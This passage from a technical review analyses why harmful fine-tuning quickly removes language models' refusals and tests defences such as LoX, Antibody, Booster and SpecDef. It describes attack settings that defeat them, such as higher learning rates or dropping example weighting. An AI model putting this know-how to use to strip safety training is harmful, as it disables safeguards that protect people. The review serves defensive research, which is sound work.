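so alignment can make the answer very unlikely by lowering only the first factor, and fine-tuning can undo this by raising the same factor. The gradient favours this route. The loss on a token with probability p has a slope of size 1 − p along that token's log-odds, which is 0.98 for an opening token with probability 0.02 and only 0.2 for a later token with probability 0.8. In the Llama-2 run, the loss and the gradient were indeed much larger at the first few positions, and the fine-tuned model departed most from the aligned one there.

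This account mostly complements the geometric ones. If the model decides how to begin its response in the same way for all harmful prompts, then harmful examples have a large common gradient, and changes along a few directions in weight space can strongly affect refusals. Chen and colleagues' ten-step run fits this well. In the later version of their study, they report that Qwen2.5-7B quickly learned to begin with "Sure, here is" and lost its safety, but kept its abilities in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. In the early version, they had described a collapse of all abilities.

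The accounts differ on what a defence must hold still. If the opening tokens decide the outcome, it should be enough to preserve their probabilities, wherever the weights go. Qi and colleagues tested this with a modified loss, which multiplies each token's gradient by

w = 2 / (1 + (p_new / p_aligned)^β),

where p_new and p_aligned are the probabilities that the current and the aligned model give to the training token. Once a token has become ten times as likely as before, w is 0.02 for β = 2 and 0.89 for β = 0.1. They set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Some runs also had a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually over the first ten updates. These are the attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat:

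| Training data | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss, warm-up | Modified loss | Modified loss, warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| SamSum (dialogue summaries) | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| GSM8K | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |

For harmful data, the protection comes from the modified loss, specifically its constraint on the first five tokens, since the rate was still 86.2% with β = 0.1 at every position. This is good evidence for the first-token account, but it doesn't exclude a weight-space explanation. Holding outputs fixed also blocks every weight change that would alter them, and the results don't include the length or direction of the updates.

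### Early damage from harmless data

On harmless datasets, warm-up alone gives nearly all the protection without reducing usefulness. Qi and colleagues' main comparison is between the modified loss with warm-up and the ordinary loss without warm-up, so it overstates the benefit of the modified loss on these datasets.

This timing fits poorly with the curvature theory, under which harmless training should miss the sensitive directions at first and do its damage later. In training on database queries, attack success rose from 1.5% to 13.6% in the first ten updates and reached only 14.9% after more than 600. In training on dialogue summaries, it reached 22.1% after ten updates and 25.5% at the end. The first ten updates made up less than 2% of the training but accounted for 86% to 90% of the rise in attack success.

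Qi and colleagues again attribute this to the opening tokens. During alignment, the model learned to begin ordinary answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the new examples start directly with the answer. This mismatch produces large gradients at the positions where refusals also begin. Gradient size can't be the full explanation, however, because AdamW divides it out. More likely, the opening tokens determine the direction of the first steps, which are long without warm-up because AdamW has no earlier gradients to average.

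### Deeper alignment

If refusals are easy to remove because they depend on a few opening tokens, alignment that reaches further into the answer should last longer. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 further on 256 examples in which a refusal follows the beginning of a harmful answer. Attacks that started the model's answer with five harmful tokens then succeeded in only 2.8% of cases. The deeper refusals also slowed or limited the damage from harmful fine-tuning, but the full run on 100 harmful examples still raised attack success to 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the original model.

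More recent work suggests that the shallowness depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly aligned models suppress each token of 200 unsafe answers. Across three models, average suppression at positions 20 to 100 rose from 3.3 with standard direct preference optimization to 9.0 when the training data was presented in stages.

The shallowness of safety behaviour may also lie more in what models write than in what they detect. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that harmful and harmless answers become easier to tell apart inside the model as the answer gets longer, but that this difference appears mainly when researchers insert the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. Harmful fine-tuning could therefore quickly change the opening words of an answer while the model keeps some of its ability to recognise harm.

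### Reversion towards the pretraining data

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) offers a different explanation, which it calls elasticity. Pretraining uses far more data than alignment does, and a model that is trained further tends to keep the patterns of the larger dataset. The paper measures this with compression, since a text takes fewer bits to store when the model predicts it better. Further training changes the model's compression of a dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If this relation is exact and pretraining used 1,000 times as much data as alignment, the fit to the alignment data changes 1,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. The theory assumes a particular data distribution, and the experiments don't systematically cover the full course of pretraining and alignment.

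Elasticity fits well with Chen and colleagues' picture of a broad basin from pretraining that contains narrower basins from alignment. It would explain why the alignment basins are narrow. It also explains why removing refusals takes so much less training than teaching them did.

The idea that fine-tuning pulls a model back towards its pretraining data fits less well with what happens after the first few updates. Such a pull should keep eroding refusals as training continues, yet attack success on the two harmless datasets had almost levelled off after ten updates. It should also erode instruction following, which is another product of alignment, but harmfully fine-tuned models still follow instructions. This second point is weaker, because the harmful examples are themselves instructions with answers and may preserve that ability.

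The explanations disagree most clearly about model size. Elasticity grows with the number of weights and the amount of pretraining data, so larger models should lose their refusals more easily. Chen and colleagues expect the opposite because larger models have wider basins. In Asif and Amiri's ten-example LoRA runs, attack success on AdvBench was 72.3% for Gemma-2-2B and 69.0% for Gemma-2-9B, and 74.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and 71.0% for Qwen2.5-14B. The larger model was slightly more resistant in both families, but three points is a small difference between single runs with unstated settings. A much better test would be to measure how many updates models of several sizes in one family need to reach a fixed attack success rate.

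## Experiments that flatten or shift the landscape

Step counts alone can't show that a basin's width determines how fast refusals disappear, because models differ in many other ways. Changing the geometry is a stronger test. If the geometry causes the fast loss of refusals, a model should withstand more fine-tuning after researchers move it away from the basin's edge or flatten the landscape around it. Several defences are designed to do this, and most of them work in the papers that introduced them. But an attacker can respond to a wider basin with a higher learning rate or more epochs, so the tests need to include both. The interventions also change things other than the geometry, such as how strongly the model refuses before fine-tuning starts.

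### Strengthening the top alignment directions

Perin and colleagues turned their analysis of the alignment update into a defence, LoX (low-rank extrapolation). It needs no training. For each weight matrix, LoX takes the part of the alignment update ΔW that lies along its k strongest output directions and adds more of it:

W_LoX = W_base + ΔW + α UₖUₖᵀΔW.

The LoX experiment on the Llama-2-7B model aligned with 65,600 examples used k = 6 and α = 1.25, which makes the six strongest pieces of the update 2.25 times as strong. The top ten pieces held only about 15% of the update's squared length, so LoX makes the whole update at most about 27% longer.

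They then fine-tuned the model with and without LoX. For comparison, they fine-tuned the original model with some safety examples added to the training data. The table shows the attack success rates on 100 AdvBench prompts after fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | No defence | LoX | Added safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Alpaca (instructions) | 32% | 9% | 4% |
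| Dolly (instructions) | 52% | 7% | 0% |
| Identity shifting | 84.3% | 42.3% | 14% |
| 100 harmful examples | 63% | 9% | 57% |

The result on harmful data is impressive because fine-tuning ran for 100 updates (five epochs in batches of five), whereas five to ten updates removed most refusals in the previous section's runs. LoX also did much better on this data than adding safety examples did, though only three were added.

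The identity-shifting result is less certain. This attack trains the model on ten examples that present it as an absolutely obedient agent. With LoX, three runs gave success rates of 12%, 38% and 77%, so the average is a poor guide to any single run. Weaker versions of LoX raised the success rate from 84.3% without a defence to 97.6% at α = 0.5 and 93.6% at α = 0.75. Moving the model steadily away from a basin edge should not make the attack more successful.

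LoX also worked unevenly on other models. On Llama-2 aligned with only 22,500 examples, it lowered the attack success rate from 47% to 13% after mathematics training but raised it from 69.3% to 81.3% after identity shifting. On two Mistral models, it lowered the rate after identity shifting from 48.3% to 16% and from 36.6% to 3.3%. After Alpaca training, it lowered the rate on each by only three points, to 77% and 66%.

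Perin and colleagues strengthened the fine-tuning on harmless data by training for six epochs at higher learning rates. For Dolly, they compared the most helpful model from each set of runs, and attack success was 33% with LoX and 60% without. LoX still clearly helped, but much of the protection seen after one epoch was gone. For mathematics at a learning rate of 0.0001, LoX gave no advantage after one or six epochs and did worse after two. This fits the prediction that a higher learning rate can cancel the benefit of a wider basin. They did not test stronger fine-tuning on harmful data, where an attacker would have the most reason to change the settings.

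### Flatter ground or stronger refusals?

To explain why LoX works, Perin and colleagues plotted the attack success rate on a surface through the aligned model. One axis points towards the LoX model. The other follows the average of the two models' fine-tuning updates, with any component along the first axis removed. Both directions have length 1, so the axes show true distances. On the surfaces for Alpaca and GSM8K, the aligned model sits in a narrow valley close to the unsafe region. The LoX model sits in a wide flat area and stays there after a similar fine-tuning update.

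This is direct evidence that LoX moves the model further from the edge along a harmless fine-tuning direction. Perin and colleagues did not plot harmful data, so the evidence doesn't extend to it. The fine-tuned models also lie outside the plotted plane, and the markers show only their projections onto it. The height of the surface at a marker therefore need not match the fine-tuned model's attack success rate.

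A larger refusal margin could also explain the flat area, as in the plots of random noise. A model that starts with twice the log-odds of refusal withstands twice as many equal updates, even if the slope and curvature are unchanged. LoX probably raises the margin, since it amplifies the part of the weights that was enough to produce refusals in the base model. Some of its sample answers to harmful requests are just "No" or "None". Before any fine-tuning, LoX lowered the model's helpfulness from 2.08 to 1.79 on a scale from 1 to 5. Recording the probability of a refusal after each update would show whether the margin starts higher, falls more slowly, or both.

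The length of the alignment update is a weaker explanation. Extending the whole update with α = 1 doubles its length, yet identity shifting still succeeded in 84.7% of cases. Extending only the top 100 directions by the same factor reduced the success rate to 7.3%. Results were similar across the three runs in both cases. This is some of the best evidence that the direction of a weight change matters for protection, although a comparison with 100 random directions of the alignment update would strengthen it.

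### Training with random weight noise

LoX moves a finished model, whereas Chen and colleagues tried to widen the basin during pretraining. Their Gaussian-augmented optimiser, GO, minimises the average loss of noisy copies of the model:

L(θ) = −E[log p(x | θ + ε)], with ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

At each step, it adds fresh noise to the weights, computes the gradient at the noisy point and applies that gradient to the original weights. They used σ = 0.01 to train a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They then fine-tuned the model on Alpaca with ordinary Adam.

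After 300,000 pretraining steps, the loss on web text was 2.94 with AdamW and 2.97 with GO. Fine-tuning raised it to 3.49 with AdamW and 3.37 with GO, so forgetting, measured by the rise in loss, was about a quarter less with GO. The GO model learned the new data almost as fast as the AdamW model, which makes it unlikely that GO merely made the weights hard to change.

Chen and colleagues also compared GO with two other methods in shorter runs of 40,000 steps. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for the weight change within a distance ρ that raises the loss most, and reduces the loss there. It needs two gradient calculations per step, so it takes twice as much compute. Continuous dropout adds noise to the activations. The table gives the loss on the original web text after adding noise to the weights, or after fine-tuning on one of three other datasets until the weights had moved a fixed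 distance. All models started with a loss between 3.05 and 3.23.

| Pretraining method | Noise of size 0.035 | Other web text (C4) | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 7.41 | 8.53 | 7.64 | 8.07 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 6.62 | 8.64 | 8.10 | 8.21 |
| SAM, ρ = 1 | 5.01 | 8.26 | 5.88 | 5.55 |
| Dropout, 0.1 | 4.97 | 10.42 | 11.79 | 11.72 |
| Dropout, 0.4 | 3.72 | 7.60 | 7.47 | 7.87 |
| GO | 3.52 | 6.69 | 4.57 | 5.18 |

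GO is the best method in every column, but the table doesn't support Chen and colleagues' broader claim of a strict correspondence between resistance to noise and resistance to forgetting. Weak dropout made the model much more resistant to noise than AdamW did, yet that model forgot far more. Strong dropout was nearly as good as GO under noise but much worse after training on mathematics or code. Flatness along random directions therefore can't be the whole reason for GO's success. (The comparison leaves out Alpaca because AdamW's losses there nearly repeat its losses under noise, which looks like a copying error.)

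These losses also come from badly damaged models. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 10.8, and three of the values are close to that or above it. The fine-tuning distance in the table is about 3.9. At a distance of 1.1, where the damage is closer to that of the Alpaca run, SAM with ρ = 1 did slightly better than GO on all three datasets. On code, the loss was 3.21 with SAM, 3.30 with GO and 5.04 with AdamW.

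Chen and colleagues describe the damage from random noise as an empirical upper bound on the damage from harmless fine-tuning, but in their own results this doesn't hold at equal distances. Noise of size 0.035 has a length of about 394 in this model, a hundred times the fine-tuning distance, yet training the GO model on code did more damage than the noise. Where the bound does hold, it requires noise a hundred times as long as the fine-tuning distance, so it doesn't help predict how far fine-tuning can safely move the weights.

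None of these experiments tested refusals. The GPT-2 model had no safety training, and Chen and colleagues found no real basin even in a Qwen2.5 model four times its size. They varied the data and the distance, but did not train on harmful examples or adjust the fine-tuning to overcome GO. A network can also become less sensitive to noise of a fixed size simply because its weights are larger. The experiment is good evidence that pretraining can reduce forgetting, but it does not show whether the same method would slow the removal of refusals.

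### Flattening the harmful loss

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, flattened the loss on harmful answers, which is the loss that an attacker minimises. They consider a company that fine-tunes models on data sent in by users, some of which may be harmful. During alignment, the company penalises

L_sharp(θ) = L_harm(θ) − min L_harm(φ), over all φ with ‖φ − θ‖ ≤ ρ.

Antibody penalises the amount by which an attacker could lower the harmful loss within a distance ρ. For small ρ, this is roughly ρ times the length of the harmful gradient, so a gradient of length 3 and ρ = 0.1 give a penalty of 0.3. "Flat" therefore means a small slope here, and the curvature could still be high. Booster, an earlier defence and one of the paper's baselines, leads to the same update but keeps the strength of the penalty constant, while Antibody adjusts it at each step.

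Antibody also changes the fine-tuning. It compares the probability of each training answer with that of a stock refusal and gives the example little weight if the refusal is more likely. A further penalty during alignment trains the model to keep refusing after a small step in the harmful direction.

The main tests trained Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, a mix of GSM8K problems and harmful answers. With a batch size of 16 and 20 epochs, each run had about 1,260 updates. A moderation model checks the answers to 699 malicious prompts, and the harmful score is the share of answers it flags.

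| Share of harmful data | Ordinary training | Booster | Antibody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.1% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 10.7% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| 15% | 19.1% | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 23.9% | 9.1% | 1.2% |
| 25% | 27.9% | 13.5% | 1.3% |

Booster almost removes the effect of a few harmful examples but becomes less effective as their share grows. A smaller harmful gradient should have this effect under AdamW. In a mixed batch, harmless examples mostly determine the scale AdamW divides by, so shrinking the harmful gradient reduces its influence on the step. If all the data are harmful, AdamW largely cancels the reduction and takes steps of the usual length. The table stops at a 25% harmful share, so it provides little evidence about training only on harmful answers.

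Antibody's scores hardly change with the share of harmful data, but most of that advantage comes from components other than flattening. At 20% harmful data, flattening alone lowered the harmful score from 23.9% to 13.0%. Adding example weighting lowered it to 4.4%, and then adding the refusal penalty lowered it to 1.2%. Antibody's adaptive flattening alone did worse than Booster's constant version, which reached 9.1%, so these results give little support to Nguyen and colleagues' theoretical reason for adjusting the flattening strength.

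Antibody's flattening alone also raised mathematics accuracy from 10.9% to 16.0%, so the lower harmful score can't be due to a general failure to learn from the training data. However, both defences trained the model on harmful answers during alignment, while ordinary alignment used only refusals. Those harmful answers came from the same enriched version of BeaverTails as the ones used in the attack, though the examples were different. The model may therefore have learned to resist that kind of text without its loss becoming flat for harmful data in general. Repeating the attack with another dataset would help to test this.

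Nguyen and colleagues strengthened the attack by training for longer and at higher learning rates. Between 10 and 100 epochs, Booster's harmful score rose considerably, whereas Antibody's stayed below 10%. Booster also failed quickly at higher learning rates, while Antibody's score began to rise strongly only at a rate of 0.0001, which is ten times the default and a fifth of the rate used for alignment. The results for Booster suggest that flattening delays the loss of refusals but does not prevent it. On AlpacaEval, with 100 epochs (about 4,400 updates), Booster lowered the harmful score only from 39.5% to 36.9%. Antibody reached 24.2%, but that comparison comes from a single run.

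The strengthened attacks left Antibody's weighting of examples in place. This is reasonable when a company runs the fine-tuning, but someone with the open weights would leave the weighting out. Only the alignment stage would then remain, and Nguyen and colleagues themselves note that defences limited to this stage may fail against many fine-tuning steps or a high learning rate.

### Gentler training on an unchanged landscape

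Safety can improve just as much without any change to the landscape. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kwak, Alssum and colleagues, 2025) argues that poor training settings cause much of the damage that people attribute to harmless data. In its experiments, a well-chosen learning rate, batch size and number of gradient steps reduced unsafe answers, as measured by keywords, from 16% to about 5%.

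This agrees with the geometric picture, since shorter or less erratic paths are more likely to stay inside a basin, and with Qi and colleagues' finding that a warm-up alone prevents most of the damage from harmless data. But the eleven-point drop came from changing the path, and it is as large as the drop that flattening alone achieved in Antibody. Tests of landscape interventions, including the defences above, therefore need to compare models that have moved the same distance. Otherwise, the intervention may only have shortened the update.

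Weight averaging, which Kwak and colleagues also study, illustrates this. A running average keeps a fraction β of its previous value and takes the rest from the current weights:

θ_avg ← βθ_avg + (1 − β)θ.

With β = 0.99, the average has moved only about half a step after ten equal steps in one direction. In a longer run, it lags by up to 99 steps. Averaging can smooth out erratic movement, but part of its benefit may come from staying close to the aligned model. The study covers ordinary fine-tuning, where the person choosing the settings wants to preserve safety. An attacker can choose the opposite settings and skip the averaging.

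### Distance and selectivity in unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, and a relearning attack is meant to restore it by further training. Relearning attacks can therefore serve as a parallel test of whether the position of the weights determines how much training a model withstands.

*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) studied image classifiers that had unlearned some of their training examples. Accuracy on these examples was about 50% after unlearning, but fine-tuning on only the remaining examples brought it back to nearly 100%. A model trained from scratch without the forgotten examples stayed at 50%, so the unlearned models must have kept something that made recovery easy. The paper links resistance to recovery with the distance between the original and unlearned weights, and it proposes moving the weights further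 away.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, object that distance ignores which weights moved. Random noise can move a model far from its original weights and ruin it without removing any knowledge selectively. Their alternative is a selectivity score, calculated before any attack. For the weight that connects input j to output i, they compute

F = |W| × (x_forget / x_retain) and R = |W| × (x_retain / x_forget),

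where x_forget and x_retain measure how active input j is on the data to forget and on the data to keep. If D contains the squared weight changes, the score is

cos(F, D) − cos(R, D).

Unlearning should resist being undone by training on the retained data if it mainly changed weights that matter for the forgotten data. A weight's gradient is proportional to its input, so if that input is zero on the retained data, training on those data can't reverse the change.

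The experiments used Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion weights and TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. The attack trained the models on both forgotten and retained data. The table gives each predictor's rank correlation with the amount relearned, so values closer to −1 indicate better predictors of resistance.

| Models | Distance | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | −0.56 | −0.92 |
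| 3 billion weights | −0.17 | −0.72 |
| Both sizes (30 models) | −0.36 | −0.78 |
| Both sizes, without the paper's own unlearning method (24 models) | −0.10 | −0.74 |

On these figures selectivity is clearly the better predictor, but the paper's averages for each unlearning method don't show the same advantage. Four methods remain after excluding the paper's own method and gradient ascent, which badly damaged the smaller model. Across their averages, the rank correlation for the model with 1 billion weights is −0.4 for distance and −0.2 for selectivity. For the model with 3 billion, it is −0.6 for distance and +0.4 for selectivity, which is the wrong sign.

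Four averages are too few to establish that distance is better. But each average combines three sizes of forgotten dataset, so the strong published correlations probably come largely from differences between those sizes. The amount of data to forget could affect both the selectivity score and the ease of relearning. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their score is much better at distinguishing pruning from methods that change all weights than at ranking those methods against each other.

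Their own method sets to zero the weights that matter most for the forgotten data and least for the rest. It had the lowest relearning scores, averaged over three attacks, in both Llama models, and it moved the weights 81 to 182 units, compared with less than 2 for the methods that don't prune. An existing pruning method moved them even further but resisted relearning less well, so a large distance may help but isn't sufficient. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the new method lowered accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 58.3% to 42.9%, and accuracy was still only 41.7% after training on harmless data. But it also lowered accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test from 78.8% to 66.8%.

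Chen and colleagues varied the attack data, which most of the refusal studies did not do, but they did not tune the attacks to each defence. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) targets speed more directly, by mixing random weights into the model to make relearning converge slowly.

The argument about silent inputs applies less well to refusals than to forgotten facts, because harmful fine-tuning uses harmful prompts, which activate the inputs that this kind of defence needs to be silent. Training could also leave the protected weights alone and change others. *Safety Anchor* makes this second objection to any defence that restricts changes inside the model, because large models have enough redundancy for an attacker to find another route to harmful answers.

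## Why step counts depend on how the weights are scaled

Booster's protection against harmful data failed quickly at higher learning rates. The curvature of the loss limits how high the learning rate can be, and therefore how fast the model can train. But some changes to a network's weights alter the curvature, the distance to the edge of a basin and the number of steps without changing any output. All three therefore depend on how a model stores its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

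### Curvature and the largest stable step

Take a loss with two weights, L = ½(100x² + y²). Its curvature is 100 along x and 1 along y, and its minimum is at zero. One step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − 100η and y by 1 − η, where η is the learning rate. At η = 0.01, x reaches zero in a single step, but y shrinks by only 1% per step and takes 230 steps to fall to a tenth of its starting value. A higher learning rate would help y. At η = 0.021, however, each step multiplies x by −1.1, so x swings from side to side and grows without limit. In general, gradient descent is stable only if

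η < 2/λ_max,

where λ_max is the largest curvature.

The sharpest direction limits the learning rate, and the flattest direction determines how long training takes at that rate. The number of steps is roughly proportional to λ_max/λ_min, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. If the curvature along x were 10 instead of 100, η could be 0.1 and y would take 22 steps instead of 230.

This ratio matters for reaching the minimum, but an attack may not need to get that far. If x and y both start at 1, the loss is 50.5, and one step at η = 0.01 lowers it to 0.49. An attacker who only needs a loss below 1 can stop there, although y has hardly changed. Harmful fine-tuning looks more like this case, since most refusals disappear within five to ten updates.

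### The same outputs with a different curvature

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that the curvature of the loss can differ between two sets of weights that compute the same function. The paper studied networks with rectified linear units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. One can rescale such a network without changing any output by multiplying all the weights of one layer by a positive number α and dividing the next layer's weights by α.

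The rescaling changes the gradient. Weights that are α times as large have to move α times as far for the same effect, so their slopes are divided by α and their curvatures by α². In the next layer, the slopes are multiplied by α and the curvatures by α². A suitable α can therefore make any minimum with nonzero curvature arbitrarily sharp.

Dinh and colleagues criticised the idea that flat minima make networks perform better on new data, but their argument applies equally to safety basins. They prove that the region of nearly constant loss around a minimum has infinite volume, because it extends through all the rescaled versions of the network. Every basin is therefore equally large by volume, but its nearest edge can be arbitrarily close. If a rescaling shrinks one layer's weights to a length of 0.01, a change of the same length can set them to zero, and the output then no longer depends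 on the input. Two models that behave identically can therefore differ greatly in their distance to the edge in the worst-case direction, and in one of them that distance can be tiny.

A model with two weights shows what this does to speed. Let the output be ab, the target 1 and the loss ½(ab − 1)². Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the output rises at a speed of

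(a² + b²)(1 − ab).

The weights (0.1, 0.1) and (1, 0.01) both give an output of 0.01. But the output starts to rise at a rate of 0.0198 from the first pair and 0.990 from the second, which is 50 times as fast.

*Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact solution for the training path of a slightly more general model. If both weights have the same learning rate, a² − b² stays constant, so an imbalance at the start never disappears. The balanced pair travels a distance of 1.27 and ends at (1, 1), while the unbalanced pair travels 0.82 and ends at about (1.27, 0.79).

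The equation also shows that the gap in speed narrows as the output grows. At an output of 0.5, the unbalanced pair is only 1.4 times as fast, and it gets there in about a quarter of the time, rather than the fiftieth that the initial speeds would suggest. The difference in step counts can therefore be much smaller than the difference in initial gradients.

The table adds two more extreme pairs with the same output and uses ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01.

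| Starting weights | Starting speed under gradient flow, relative to (0.1, 0.1) | Steps to an output of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 1 | About 230 |
| (1, 0.01) | 50 | About 59 |
| (10, 0.001) | 5,000 | 1 |
| (100, 0.0001) | 500,000 | Overshoots to 99, then diverges |

The curvature near the target is about a² + b², or 10,000 for the last pair, so the largest stable learning rate for that pair is about 0.0002. At a fixed learning rate, making the weights less balanced speeds up training until the curvature is too high for that rate and training becomes unstable.

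### A defence that raises curvature

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try to use this breakdown to protect models whose weights are public in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. Their defence, SpecDef, multiplies the largest singular values of some weight matrices by a large number and adds layers that cancel the effect on the outputs. The sharper landscape should force an attacker to use learning rates so low that training has almost no effect. SpecDef changed scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning by at most one percentage point, even with a multiplier of a billion.

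This is the opposite of the flattening defences. Rosati and colleagues argue that flattening alone would allow larger stable steps. Both strategies can make sense because they assume different attackers. Flattening reduces the slope, which slows an attack at a fixed learning rate. If the attacker instead raises the learning rate as far as stability allows, high curvature limits the step size. Booster's failure at higher learning rates fits this account.

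The theory behind SpecDef uses standard results on how many steps gradient methods need. For Nesterov's method, an accelerated form of gradient descent, and a bowl-shaped loss, this number is

√(2L‖θ₀ − θ*‖²/ε) − 1.

Here L is the limit on the curvature, θ₀ the starting weights, θ* the minimum and ε the excess loss that the attacker accepts. The formula gives a number of steps that is always enough, and quadrupling L roughly doubles that number. A particular run may need far fewer steps, as it did for the attacker with a target loss of 1. Raising L therefore removes the guarantee that training will be fast, but it doesn't ensure that training will be slow.

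In the experiments, SpecDef mostly made training diverge instead of slowing it down. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmful answers from BeaverTails with AdamW. They counted the steps until the model scored above 60% on the harmful task or its perplexity doubled, which they treat as divergence. A low count can mean a successful attack or divergence, and only the final score distinguishes the two. The table gives averages over three runs.

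| Learning rate | No defence | Multiplier of 1,000 | Multiplier of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 293 steps, score 62% | 33 steps, score 67% | 10 steps, score 4% |
| 0.00001 | 63 steps, score 65% | 13 steps, score 62% | 10 steps, score 3% |
| 0.00003 | 40 steps, score 75% | 10 steps, score 25% | 10 steps, score 3% |

With the largest multiplier, every run diverged within ten steps and the model gave almost no harmful answers. This protects against an attacker who trains the released weights as they are. But with a multiplier of 1,000, the model passed the target in about a ninth of the usual steps at the lowest learning rate, although perplexity doubled in at least one run. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that small multipliers can speed up training and intend SpecDef to work only with large ones.

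One apparent slowdown comes from a test in which a model relearned hazardous knowledge that its developers had removed. At the lowest learning rate, a multiplier of 1,000 raised the average from 120 steps to 176, with a standard deviation of 288. That average may not be close to the length of any single run, because the same figures would result if two runs diverged after 10 steps and a third was still below the target at 510, the longest run in the comparison.

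In the same test, the learning rate also made a large difference for older defences. A model protected by TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, had not relearned the knowledge after 510 steps at a learning rate of 0.000001, but needed only 66 steps at ten times that rate. An unprotected Llama model took 93 steps at the lower rate and 20 at the higher one. TAR slowed relearning at both rates, but a test at the lower rate alone would have suggested that it prevented relearning. All ten earlier defences that Rosati and colleagues tested failed at some learning rate.

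Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker with enough knowledge can undo a broad class of such defences, including SpecDef, using compute that grows linearly with model size.

### Hitting times and certificates

A developer who wants to promise that an attack will be slow needs a precise definition of its duration. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define the hitting time as

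τ(θ; A) = the smallest t for which E[L(θₜ)] ≤ ε,

where θ is the released model, L the attacker's loss, ε the loss that counts as success and E the average over the randomness of training. A is the attack, which includes the choice of weights to train, the optimiser, the learning rates and the way it samples examples. If the loss never gets that low, the hitting time is infinite. The definition makes clear that a model has no hitting time of its own, only one for each attack.

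A certificate is a lower bound on the hitting time, calculated from the released model and valid for every attack in a stated family. For example, a certificate of 1,000 updates means that no such attack succeeds in fewer. Rosati and colleagues prove a limit on certificates that use only quantities unaffected by rescaling, such as the model's outputs or the amount of information those outputs contain about a dangerous topic. These certificates give the same bound for all equivalent versions of a model. Because the bound must hold for every version, it cannot exceed the shortest hitting time among them.

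In the two-weight model, a certificate based only on the output of 0.01 can guarantee no more than one step at a learning rate of 0.01. The pair (0.1, 0.1) needs about 230 steps, but the certificate must also hold for (10, 0.001), which has the same output and needs only one. The theorem doesn't rule out useful certificates, because every equivalent version of a model might need many steps, but a developer would need more than the outputs to show that.

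Language models allow rescalings of this kind in their attention layers because part of the calculation uses only the product of two matrices. Rosati and colleagues applied one such rescaling to a model with 6.9 billion weights. The outputs stayed the same, but the median number of updates needed to reach 60% accuracy on the training questions, which tested hazardous knowledge, rose from 125 to 225. The researchers made only three runs of each version and checked accuracy every 25 updates, but the difference is clear because the original took 100 to 125 updates and the rescaled version took 225 to 250. However, the difference is fairly small, less than a factor of two, and it concerns knowledge rather than refusals.

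Those runs used plain gradient descent on small batches with all weights trainable. An attack that trains only some of the weights could give a different result. If a rescaling changes only frozen weights and doesn't change how the loss depends on the trained weights, the gradient and the hitting time stay the same.

### What Adam changes

Most of the harmful fine-tuning runs with a known optimiser used AdamW, whose steps depend much less on the size of the gradient than those of plain gradient descent. With a learning rate of 0.01, Adam's first step moves both weights of the two-weight model by 0.01, which raises the output by 0.0021 from (0.1, 0.1) and by 0.0102 from (1, 0.01). The output therefore rises about five times as fast from the unbalanced pair, compared with 50 times as fast under gradient descent.

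The dependence on scale remains with Adam, because a change in b still has a larger effect on the output when a is large. The first Adam step changes the output by roughly η(|a| + |b|), whereas the first gradient descent step changes it by an amount proportional to η(a² + b²). For very unbalanced weights, Adam therefore reduces the effect of rescaling to about its square root. If all later Adam steps had the same length as the first, reaching an output of 0.5 would take 61 steps from (0.1, 0.1), 36 from (1, 0.01) and 5 from (10, 0.001).

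SpecDef with a small multiplier probably sped up training because the enlarged singular values amplify the effect of changes to other weights, just as a = 10 amplifies a change in b. Rosati and colleagues attribute the speed-up to larger gradients, which is a weaker explanation because Adam divides out the size of the gradient. With a much larger multiplier, even the smallest useful step changes the outputs too much and training diverges.

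The stability limit of 2/λ_max doesn't carry over directly to Adam either. Near a minimum, plain gradient descent takes shorter steps as the slope decreases, whereas Adam can keep taking nearly full-length steps and jump back and forth across a narrow valley. The analysis behind SpecDef excludes adaptive optimisers, and the rescaling theory in the certificates paper covers only plain gradient descent, so the evidence that scaling matters for AdamW is mainly experimental.

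### Measurements that do not depend on scaling

Measurements of basins and gradients differ in how they respond when one layer is multiplied by α and the next divided by it:

| Measurement | Unchanged by the rescaling? |
|---|---|
| Basin width under noise of the same size for every weight | No |
| Basin width under noise in proportion to each layer's length | Yes |
| Largest curvature, or the sum of all curvatures | No |
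| Cosine between two gradients | No |
| Difference between two models' output probabilities | Yes |
| Steps to a given attack success rate, with gradient descent or Adam | No |

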